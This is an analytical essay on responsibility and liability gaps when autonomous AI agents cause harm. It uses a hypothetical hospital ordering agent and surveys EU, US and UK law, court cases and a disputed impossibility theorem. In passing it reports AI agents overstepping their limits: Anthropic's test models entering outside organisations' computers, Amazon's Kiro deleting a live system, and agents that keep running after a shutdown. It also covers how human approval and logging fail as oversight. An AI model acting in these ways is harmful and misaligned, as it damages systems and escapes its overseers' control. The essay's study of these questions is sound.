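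Even a complete log covers only the coordination that passes through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation outside that channel, AUDITA did not assign blame wrongly, but it could not trace part of the responsibility. In the hospital, the log might miss the manager telling the pharmacist in the corridor to stop holding up the queue.

### Knowledge and control after the fact

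A good record can show whether an excuse is valid. If the log shows that the pharmacist's screen read "cancel duplicate order", that he had 60 requests waiting and that he answered this one in four seconds, that is enough to establish that the task was impossible. If it shows that he had both orders in front of him and an empty queue, he no longer has that excuse. If the manager says she didn't know the agent confused standing orders with duplicates, a log of the warnings she received and opened would test that claim.

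An audit trail mostly helps with answerability. A manager with a good record can tell the patient who decided what and on what information, and a health authority can check her account. This does much to close the two accountability gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, although the agent's reasons may remain unclear.

An audit trail cannot close the culpability gap, however. A record made at 2:14 a.m. cannot give the pharmacist knowledge he lacked at 2:13, or let the manager stop a cancellation that has already taken effect. If everyone took proper care and nobody could have foreseen the mistake, an accurate log will only give the patient better evidence that nobody is to blame.

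A record can change who is responsible for the next harm. Suppose the log shows that the agent cancelled another standing order a month earlier, and that the patient came to no harm because a nurse had a spare dose. From then on, the manager could have known about the problem. Anthropic was in a similar position after its first test incident, which was recorded in transcripts it had not read closely. If somebody at the hospital had the job of reading such entries and the time to do it, ignorance is no longer much of an excuse. If the hospital collected the entries but gave nobody that job, whoever made that decision is at fault.

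## Does the law leave anyone without a remedy?

An audit trail may show that nobody at the hospital deserves blame for the missed dose. The patient may still be entitled to compensation, because several branches of law make people or companies pay for harm even when they are not to blame. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the responsibility gap from a liability gap, in which the victims of an autonomous system bear the losses themselves. Either gap can occur without the other, since a careful manufacturer may have to pay in full, and a reckless driver with no money or insurance may leave the victim with nothing.

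### Liability without blame

The most familiar claim is for negligence. The patient has to prove that somebody took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this made him ill. The standard is objective, so a manager who did her best can still fall short of it. But if the provider, the manager and the pharmacist all took reasonable care, as the original hospital case assumes, the claim fails.

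An employer also pays for wrongs that its staff commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a clerk had carelessly cancelled the order, the patient could have claimed against the hospital without showing that the manager did anything wrong. An AI agent is not an employee, and in law it cannot be careless, so there may be no wrong for the hospital to answer for. Replacing the clerk with an agent could therefore deprive the patient of his easiest claim. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", partly so that the law does not give organisations perverse incentives when they decide whether to adopt a technology. A hospital would have such an incentive to replace clerks with agents if it had to pay for clerks' careless mistakes but not for the same mistakes made by agents.

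Strict liability requires no fault. Many legal systems apply it to keeping dangerous animals or using explosives, but courts are unlikely to extend it to buying drugs. Product liability is more promising. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care in making it, so the patient has to prove a defect rather than carelessness.

The details vary by country, but the hospital case would probably come out roughly like this:

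| Claim | The agent cancelled the order alone | The pharmacist approved the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails if everyone took proper care | May succeed against the hospital if it gave him an impossible task |
| Employer's liability | Probably fails, because no employee made the mistake | Succeeds if he approved carelessly |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Probably fails | Probably fails |
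| Product liability | May succeed against the provider | May succeed against the provider |

The pharmacist's approval can help the patient's case, because the hospital has to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness. If he had only nine seconds to decide, he may not have been careless, but the patient can then argue that the hospital was careless to give him so little time. A halt can therefore create a new legal claim.

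A company will find it hard to escape liability by blaming its AI. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812. The paper adds that such a claim can succeed only when the harm is distinct, the victim is identifiable, the harm has a single chain of causes, and a competent tribunal is available. A patient harmed by two AI agents that each cancelled the same order would find it harder to win such a claim.

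Criminal law is different because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, although gross negligence can be enough when someone dies. If everyone at the hospital took proper care, nobody committed such a crime, and the culpability gap remains. Most people would think that right, since the alternative is to imprison someone who did nothing wrong. Some countries can also convict an organisation. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care, and senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. This helps with the problem of many hands, but a conviction still requires a serious failure by somebody.

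### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to bring the directive into national law. An EU directive binds governments, not private companies, so if the patient's country misses the deadline, he generally cannot sue the provider under the directive itself.

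The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles several points that would have been doubtful under the 1985 rules. Software is a product, even if the customer only rents it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. The hospital would not normally be liable under these rules, because it only uses the agent, but an organisation that builds a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

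Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning, and the preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. This is almost a direct reply to Matthias, who thought it unjust to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a machine learned after it left the factory. The directive makes the manufacturer pay even if it is blameless, because the EU regards no-fault liability as the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern technology.

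A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. It keeps that control as long as it can supply updates, as the provider of the hospital's agent probably could. Warnings are also a weak defence, because a provider cannot make an unsafe agent safe by listing every mistake the agent might make.

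Two further rules apply to halts. The first is that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the preamble's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A provider that relies on a pharmacist to read 209 requests in a shift should expect him to lose concentration too. The second is that if the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarms mentioned in the preamble, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. A company that sells control software to hold dangerous actions might similarly be liable if the software let one through.

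The pharmacist's approval would do little to protect the provider against the patient. When a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Only fault by the victim, or by someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce it. Nor can the manufacturer limit its liability to the victim by contract. Depending on national law and perhaps on its contract with the hospital, the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards, and a recorded approval could greatly affect how much each of them pays.

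### Proving that software was defective

The patient still has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Few patients could do this without seeing how the agent works, so the directive gives them some help.

If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The provider may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that a layman can follow. If it fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

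The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. According to the preamble, a product breaks those rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. So when a required log is missing, the patient loses evidence, but the burden of proof shifts to the provider.

Finally, the case may be so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove, even after the provider has disclosed its evidence. He then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his illness, without explaining how the agent works inside. The provider can try to rebut all these presumptions, and a detailed log would be its best evidence.

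These rules are limited in the hospital case because the patient would be suing the provider, while the hospital probably holds the record of what the pharmacist saw. The directive leaves it to national law whether a court can order a third party to hand over evidence. The patient may therefore need help from the hospital, which has its own reasons to withhold the record.

### Who still gets nothing under the directive?

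Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. The company's own knowledge is not the test. Governments may exclude this defence for particular kinds of product.

The defence brings back the dispute about how specific foresight has to be. The provider might describe the defect narrowly and argue that nobody could have discovered that a note about surgical gloves would lead the agent to cancel this patient's drugs. The patient would describe it more broadly, as a failure to check what orders are for before cancelling them, and argue that an ordinary test with two orders for one drug would have revealed it. The patient seems to have the better argument, because a defect is a property of the product and not a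 single event. But some harmful behaviour could conceivably escape every known test, and its victim might then go without compensation in a country that keeps the defence.

The directive excludes other victims altogether. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own, so a customer whose AI agent wastes his savings has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes this exclusion and reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its own AI agent.

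The organisations whose computers Anthropic's models entered would get nothing under the directive either. It compensates only human beings, and it excludes property that they use only for work. It also applies only once a company has placed a product on the market or put it into service, which may not be true of a model still in testing. The organisations would have to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or breach of some other law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the recent incidents have intensified the debate over liability, including liability for harm during testing.

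### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which either have a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or emergency triage, or are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. An agent that orders drugs does not obviously belong in either group. Unless it does, those duties may not apply at the hospital.

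Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists identifying risks and letting the deployer monitor how the system operates among the purposes of these records. The duty was due to begin in 2026, but the EU postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 follow the same timetable.

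The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble comes closer to an enforced halt. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* recommends that, where appropriate, systems have built-in constraints that the systems themselves cannot override.

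The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

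These rules would be useful to the pharmacist but incomplete. They cover his competence and his power to refuse. "Support" might include enough time to read each request, though the Act does not set a minimum. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places too much of the duty on providers, when automation bias also depends on the design and context of the work. The provider can warn the pharmacist that people tend to trust machines too much, but the hospital decides how many requests he has to answer.

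The six-month minimum is also short. Under the product liability rules, the patient has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and whom to hold liable. A hospital could lawfully delete its logs after six months and face a claim two years later with nothing to show how the cancellation happened. Even a log that was kept may be of limited use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool requests miss failures of delegation and oversight. Such a log would contain the pharmacist's approval but might not show whether he had really reviewed anything.

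Articles 14 and 26 help to prove responsibility, and they also create duties that somebody can breach. If the hospital gives the job to an untrained person, it has broken the law whether or not anyone comes to harm. But the penalty is a fine, which goes to public funds. The patient would have to bring a separate claim, where he could use the breach as evidence.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

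A second EU directive would have helped people who sue the deployer. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a "presumption of causality" to make it easier to show that an AI system caused the damage. If the patient had proved that the hospital neglected its oversight duties, for example, a court might have presumed that this neglect led to the cancellation.

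The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, and members of the European Parliament argued about the decision a year later. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission blamed reluctant national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules as partial substitutes. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview published a few days before the debate that fines punish companies without compensating victims. In Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, while the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

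Benifei's point is hard to answer as far as the AI Act is concerned. The product liability rules are a better substitute, but only for people who suffer a kind of harm those rules cover and can sue the provider. Someone injured because a deployer used a sound product badly still has to prove negligence under national law. The patient in the hospital case could easily be in that position if the agent worked as described and the manager gave it the wrong rules.

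### California and Britain

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, its law AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out arguments like Air Canada's.

However, AB 316 does not create liability. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The provider could not tell a Californian jury that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated the cancellation and present the pharmacist's signed approval as evidence that he was at fault. The law therefore removes a bad excuse but leaves the responsibility gap largely unchanged.

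Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by setting out in advance who is responsible for a machine. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation if the car drives badly. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, for which senior managers can also be liable. The government plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

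Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, people injured by an insured car that was driving itself do not have to wait for anyone to establish fault. The insurer compensates them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. This closes most of the liability gap but leaves others to decide who was to blame.

Under the British Act, a car that needs to hand control back must give a clear request and enough time to respond, and the person keeps the immunity until that time runs out. The car must also cope safely if nobody responds. These rules are much fairer than the pharmacist's situation, where he becomes responsible as soon as a request appears on his screen. The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, though, because Uber was paying her to supervise a test car that nobody had authorised to drive itself.

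### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how a court may divide responsibility between a person and a company when the law does not settle it beforehand. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

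Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault, but argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla could have made the system refuse to operate on those roads, so the plaintiffs were in effect complaining about the lack of an enforced halt.

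In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

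In that case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find important data from the time of the crash. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer, and the car had also sent a copy to Tesla. A log can help prove fault only if the company that holds it produces it, which is why the EU's presumption against defendants who withhold evidence is so valuable.

The verdict also shows how a human's mistake can reduce what a company owes. Suppose the hospital's patient lost €100,000, and a court found the provider one-third responsible and the pharmacist two-thirds. If each party pays only its own share, as in the Tesla case, the provider owes about €33,000. Under the EU directive, the patient could collect the whole €100,000 from the provider, which could then try to recover some of it from the hospital. The patient might receive the full sum under either rule, because the hospital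 pays for its pharmacist's carelessness. A victim is worse off if the careless person is a private customer with too little money to pay their share.

Medsker and Virmani argue that mandatory human review often protects the company from liability by giving it both a legal defence and a person to blame. They describe how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been broader than they should have been. How much such an argument helps in court depends on the country and on who makes it. A provider can use a customer's approval to reduce what it owes where courts divide damages by fault, but this helps it much less under the EU's product rules. The argument helps the hospital least, because the careless approver is its own employee.

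### Weapons and command responsibility

In war, holding someone responsible depends more on prosecuting individuals, so the requirement of a guilty mind matters most there. Sparrow asked who should stand trial when an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. Under existing law, the answer is clear when somebody intended the killing, but much less clear when nobody did.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. But the directive is department policy, and breaking it is not in itself a war crime.

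Governments have also discussed these weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group that met in Geneva in 2026 had been working on a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and was due to report to a review conference in November. The draft is not legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, a single country can block it.

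On the usual reading, command responsibility does not fill the gap, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she fails to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A drone that mistakes a funeral for a military gathering has no intentions, so it commits no crime for which the commander could share the guilt. Even if courts extended the doctrine to machines, the "should have known" standard would not cover a strike that no reasonable commander could have foreseen.

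Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with a crime of her own. She would be guilty if she sent the drone to kill civilians, or knew that it would kill them in the ordinary course of events. If she knew only that it might, she would probably not be guilty under the Rome Statute's usual standard of intent and knowledge. Himmelreich's argument that she controls the risk may well show that she must answer for the deaths, but it does not show that she committed a war crime.

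Michael Carey argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that nothing can relieve commanders of responsibility for how they conduct a battle. That is true of their duties, but it doesn't make them guilty of a crime whenever something goes wrong. He is more persuasive when he argues that approving a machine's targets within seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between drone and operator, and operators who keep the link face more targets than they can properly review.

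Carey would attach responsibility to two earlier decisions that commanders can make at human speed. The commander chooses a program, which fixes what kinds of target a weapon may attack and how independently it may act. She also divides the battlefield into areas, limits the weapon's autonomy in each according to the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and sets when the permission expires. The drone carries this map, so it can switch to a more restrictive mode without a radio signal when it crosses a boundary or the time runs out. This works like an enforced halt triggered by place or time, although navigation errors could still put the drone on the wrong side of a boundary.

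Each boundary has a named author and a time stamp, so an investigator can check whether the commander classified the area correctly and whether the weapon deserved its safety rating. Drawing the map is itself the decision the commander must answer for, so the record is more than evidence of responsibility. But the record may also show that the drone attacked a funeral even though she had classified the area sensibly, using the best information available.

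She would then have a good defence. Her country would be responsible if its armed forces violated the laws of war, and might owe the other state compensation. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not be a violation, and individual victims usually cannot enforce such a claim directly. The families of the dead could be left with no culprit, and with no compensation unless the state chose to offer it.

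## Are some systems beyond any halt or record?

People who rely on halts, records and laws assume that somebody could fairly answer for a harm if the system were run well enough. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue that this stops being true once AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a feedback loop with people. Beyond that point, they say, no scheme can properly assign responsibility to individuals, and adding oversight or audits doesn't help. They present this as a mathematical theorem and compare its structure to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If they are right, a hospital could install halts, logs and reviewers and still have nobody it could fairly hold responsible for a harm.

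### Four axioms

Tibebu and Shemtaga give each human or AI member i of a system a share ρᵢ of the responsibility for a type of outcome, such as a missed dose. They think any acceptable way of assigning these shares must meet four conditions.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 |
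| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member's share is more than trivial | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some i |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σρᵢ = 1 |

Here CEᵢ is how much member i's action changed the probability of the outcome, and κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what member i did and knew. The minimum share, τ, can be any fixed number above zero.

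The theorem also requires a measure of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate by multiplying an agent's executive autonomy by its epistemic autonomy. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the agent's actions that its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A loop of three

Suppose the hospital's agent sends order changes to the supplier's agent, which offers delivery options to the pharmacist. The pharmacist's choice goes back to the hospital's agent, which adjusts its next order. The patient's outcome then depends on how all three react to one another, so neither the pharmacist nor either agent can predict it well.

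Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that no member's share, κᵢ, can then exceed 1 minus the autonomy product of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. The shares of n members can therefore total at most n times that limit, which is less than 1 whenever the product is above 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

If both agents score 0.9 on each kind of autonomy, the product is 0.81, which is above 0.667. Each of the three shares can then be at most 0.19, so together they cover no more than 0.57 of the responsibility, and no one bears the remaining 0.43 or more. If halts cut the hospital agent's executive autonomy to 0.7, the product falls to 0.63 and each share can rise to 0.37. The shares could then total as much as 1.11, so the limit no longer prevents them from covering all the responsibility.

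On these terms, halts help only by making an agent less autonomous. A more informative screen could also help by reducing epistemic autonomy, but reading a log after the harm changes neither number. The claim that oversight cannot help is partly a matter of definition, because Tibebu and Shemtaga count any oversight that helps as a reduction in autonomy.

Oddly, the theorem implies that adding a halt can create a responsibility gap. An agent that acts alone and takes no feedback forms no loop with people, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility for such systems is always assignable, however autonomous they are. If the hospital then adds a halt, and the agent revises its plans when the pharmacist refuses, the agent and the pharmacist form a loop with a threshold of only 0.5. With epistemic autonomy at 0.9, halts would have to bring executive autonomy below 0.56 to close the gap they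 had created. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest keeping agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. But reviewers correct an agent through those responses, and Baum and colleagues want corrections to reach it quickly.

They also propose estimating executive autonomy from records of approvals and refusals. A pharmacist who approved everything without reading it would bring the estimate close to zero, and the system would look easy to govern.

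Even when the shares add up to 1, much of the responsibility may belong to software. In the example with halts, the pharmacist's share is at most 0.37, so the two agents together hold at least 0.63. The patient cannot get an apology or compensation from either agent.

### Does the proof work?

The axioms conflict even in some cases that involve no AI and no loop. Suppose a man drops a brick from a bridge over a quiet road, with a one in a hundred chance of hitting a car, and the brick kills a driver. The foreseeability bound limits the man's share of responsibility to 0.01. The driver also contributed by being there, but could not have foreseen a higher risk than the man could, so their shares add up to at most 0.02. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. Yet hardly anyone would doubt that the man is responsible.

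κᵢ measures how probable the harm was, but a danger can be easy to foresee without being likely. The man knew that the brick might hit someone. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the limit partly on a legal theory that makes liability proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That is a different probability, because it is judged after the harm, when it is almost certain that the brick killed the driver.

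The example also contradicts their claim that an acceptable scheme always exists below the threshold. To prove that claim, they assume that the members' κᵢ add up to at least 1, citing a legal test for whether somebody's conduct was among the causes of a harm. That test doesn't establish how probable the harm was. In the loop with halts, 0.37 is only an upper limit on each κᵢ. If the missed dose had a one in a thousand chance of happening whatever each member did, the real limit on each share is about 0.001.

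The argument for the impossibility above the threshold has a similar flaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that autonomy limits how much information any member has about what the agents will do, and conclude that it limits the probability of the outcome by the same proportion. But someone with no information about a coin toss can still give heads a probability of one half, while their reasoning would put the limit at zero. One formula in their appendix includes the outcome's overall probability as a separate term, but the final result omits it. If each member of the loop acted in a way that left a 40% chance of a missed dose, the limits would add up to 1.2, so the shares could add up to 1 however autonomous the agents were.

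The theorem also excludes, by definition, the people who set the system up, including the manager and the provider, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. To show that every such loop produces these outcomes, Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members respond to one another. But it can change what they respond to, as it did when the clerk corrected the agent about surgical gloves. The manager could also have kept standing orders out of the agent's reach.

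A simulation of 3,000 random systems matched the theorem perfectly, but it calculated the missing share from the theorem's own formula, so a match was almost inevitable. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulation tests only whether their model is consistent. They have not measured autonomy in any deployed system, and the theorem gives no good reason to think that any deployed system is beyond accountability.

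### Is responsibility a fixed quantity?

Completeness assumes every harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, building on work by Michael Zimmerman, calls this the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each has done everything a lone assassin would have done. It is hard to see why the presence of a second assassin should halve the responsibility of the first, or vice versa, so both are fully responsible and their shares add up to 2.

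Shares of responsibility can also add up to less than 1. Suppose it took both bullets to kill the man. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then only partly responsible, since each shot only contributed to the death, though Zimmerman disagrees. If the second gun had instead gone off by itself, the first assassin's part would have been the same, and nobody would have to bear the rest. In Kaiserman's view, people's responsibility depends on their own causal contribution, control and foresight.

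So if the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent each cancel the order, the hospital's manager cannot halve her responsibility by blaming the supplier. AUDITA's grade for each cancellation, by contrast, is ½ when either would have been enough and 1 when both were needed, which is another reason not to read the grades as shares of blame.

Tibebu and Shemtaga reply to critics of Completeness that a weaker version only moves the threshold. If a scheme has to assign just half of the responsibility, for example, the threshold for a loop of three rises to 0.833. This does not answer Kaiserman, who denies that there is a total to divide. They also point out that courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, which is hard to reconcile with shares that add up to 1.

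Compensation, unlike blame, involves dividing a fixed sum, because a patient who lost €100,000 should not collect €200,000. Foresight matters for blame, but the law often makes companies pay for harm they could not have foreseen, so the foreseeability bound does not suit compensation. The axioms combine a rule for dividing compensation with a rule for assigning blame, so it is not surprising that they conflict.

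### One person who could decide either way

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove a narrower result that is more useful for designing halts. They consider decisions with two possible outcomes, and count people as responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have prevented it whatever the others did. A gap is an outcome that nobody could have prevented alone. They prove that a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events includes a moment when one member could have guaranteed either outcome.

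Their main example is the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it. But if the missiles should have been launched and weren't, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch. Requiring two pharmacists to approve an urgent drug order would have the same effect. Both would be responsible for a wrong approval, but neither could have guaranteed that the order was approved.

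A halt with a single decider avoids this, provided the decider knows which choice leads to which outcome. Naumov and Tao compare a decider who doesn't know this to a man drawing straws, who could have picked the other straw but had no way of knowing which was short. A pharmacist is in much the same position if his screen doesn't show what each order is for. He must also be able to guarantee the outcome. If the supplier's agent can close the order after he refuses to cancel it, he can't guarantee that the patient will get the drug.

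### Harm from harmless steps

That difficulty does not depend on any theorem about autonomy. Suppose the hospital has enough of a patient's drug to cover a two-day delay. Its agent delays the next order by a day to combine it with another, the supplier's agent adds a day to fill a lorry, and the courier's agent adds a day to avoid a closed road. The three agents could settle all this in seconds. The drug arrives three days late and the patient misses a dose. Each company lets its agent make one-day changes without asking, so nothing triggers a halt, and each company's log shows that its agent followed the rules.

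A better trigger would hold any change that moves a delivery past the day the patient's supply runs out. But the courier's software would then need the hospital's stock figures, and three companies would have to agree on the rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how an organisation's power to set such controls depends on who runs the system. An organisation can change any agent in a system it runs alone, but in a system it shares with partners, its power depends on what they have agreed, and on the open internet it may be dealing with agents whose owners it cannot identify. From conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, except in software development, so most of this problem has yet to occur.

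Harmless steps can also add up to harm inside one organisation. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or one agent managed eight others that each wrote a part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

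Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix the dangers they found. Across the models tested, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Having agents review each part did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent authorized to change any part. The size of the problem is hard to predict, since Mythos Preview's teams scored only 3 points worse than the single agent on a second task, recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic.

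This is a reason not to rely on a halt before each step, because every part can look fine on its own. The number of halts also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents each stopped 209 times a day, reading their requests at a minute each would take about 35 hours a day. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that when approvals arrive faster than people can understand them, somebody still has the authority to approve, but nobody knows enough to answer for the decision. Better tools raise the number of approvals one person can handle, but enough agents will always exceed it. More automatic checks may make things worse, because reviewers start reading the check results instead of the work. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and they may be too optimistic about review at low volumes, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

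Their solution is to make people responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, so it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. The search for that actor often fails. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), automated methods are much better at finding which agent went wrong than at finding the decisive step, and longer logs tend to be more ambiguous.

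The system's owner also needs a halt that reaches all of it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may keep working after someone stops the agent that launched them. They suggest passing each shutdown signal down the chain of agents and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

### Joint liability and group responsibility

Under joint liability, the patient would not have to work out which delay mattered most. He could collect the full amount from any one liable company, as he could from the provider under the EU's product rules, even if another had gone bankrupt. Each company would also have a reason to check its partners' agents before connecting to them. But joint liability helps only against companies that are already liable, and if each one-day delay was reasonable, perhaps none of them is. To protect this patient, a law would have to make companies that connect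 their agents pay without proof of fault, or make them buy insurance together.

The companies might also be responsible as a group. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves acknowledge that their obstacle disappears if several members can be responsible together, though they leave the details for later work. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares assigning responsibility among many agents to the task courts already face with a corporation.

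The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found poor safety procedures throughout the company, and ships had sailed with open doors before. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but the judge threw out the cases. Communication inside the company was so bad that nobody could prove the employees had known about the earlier incidents. The company's disorder helped to protect its staff, which is a good reason to be able to hold the company itself responsible.

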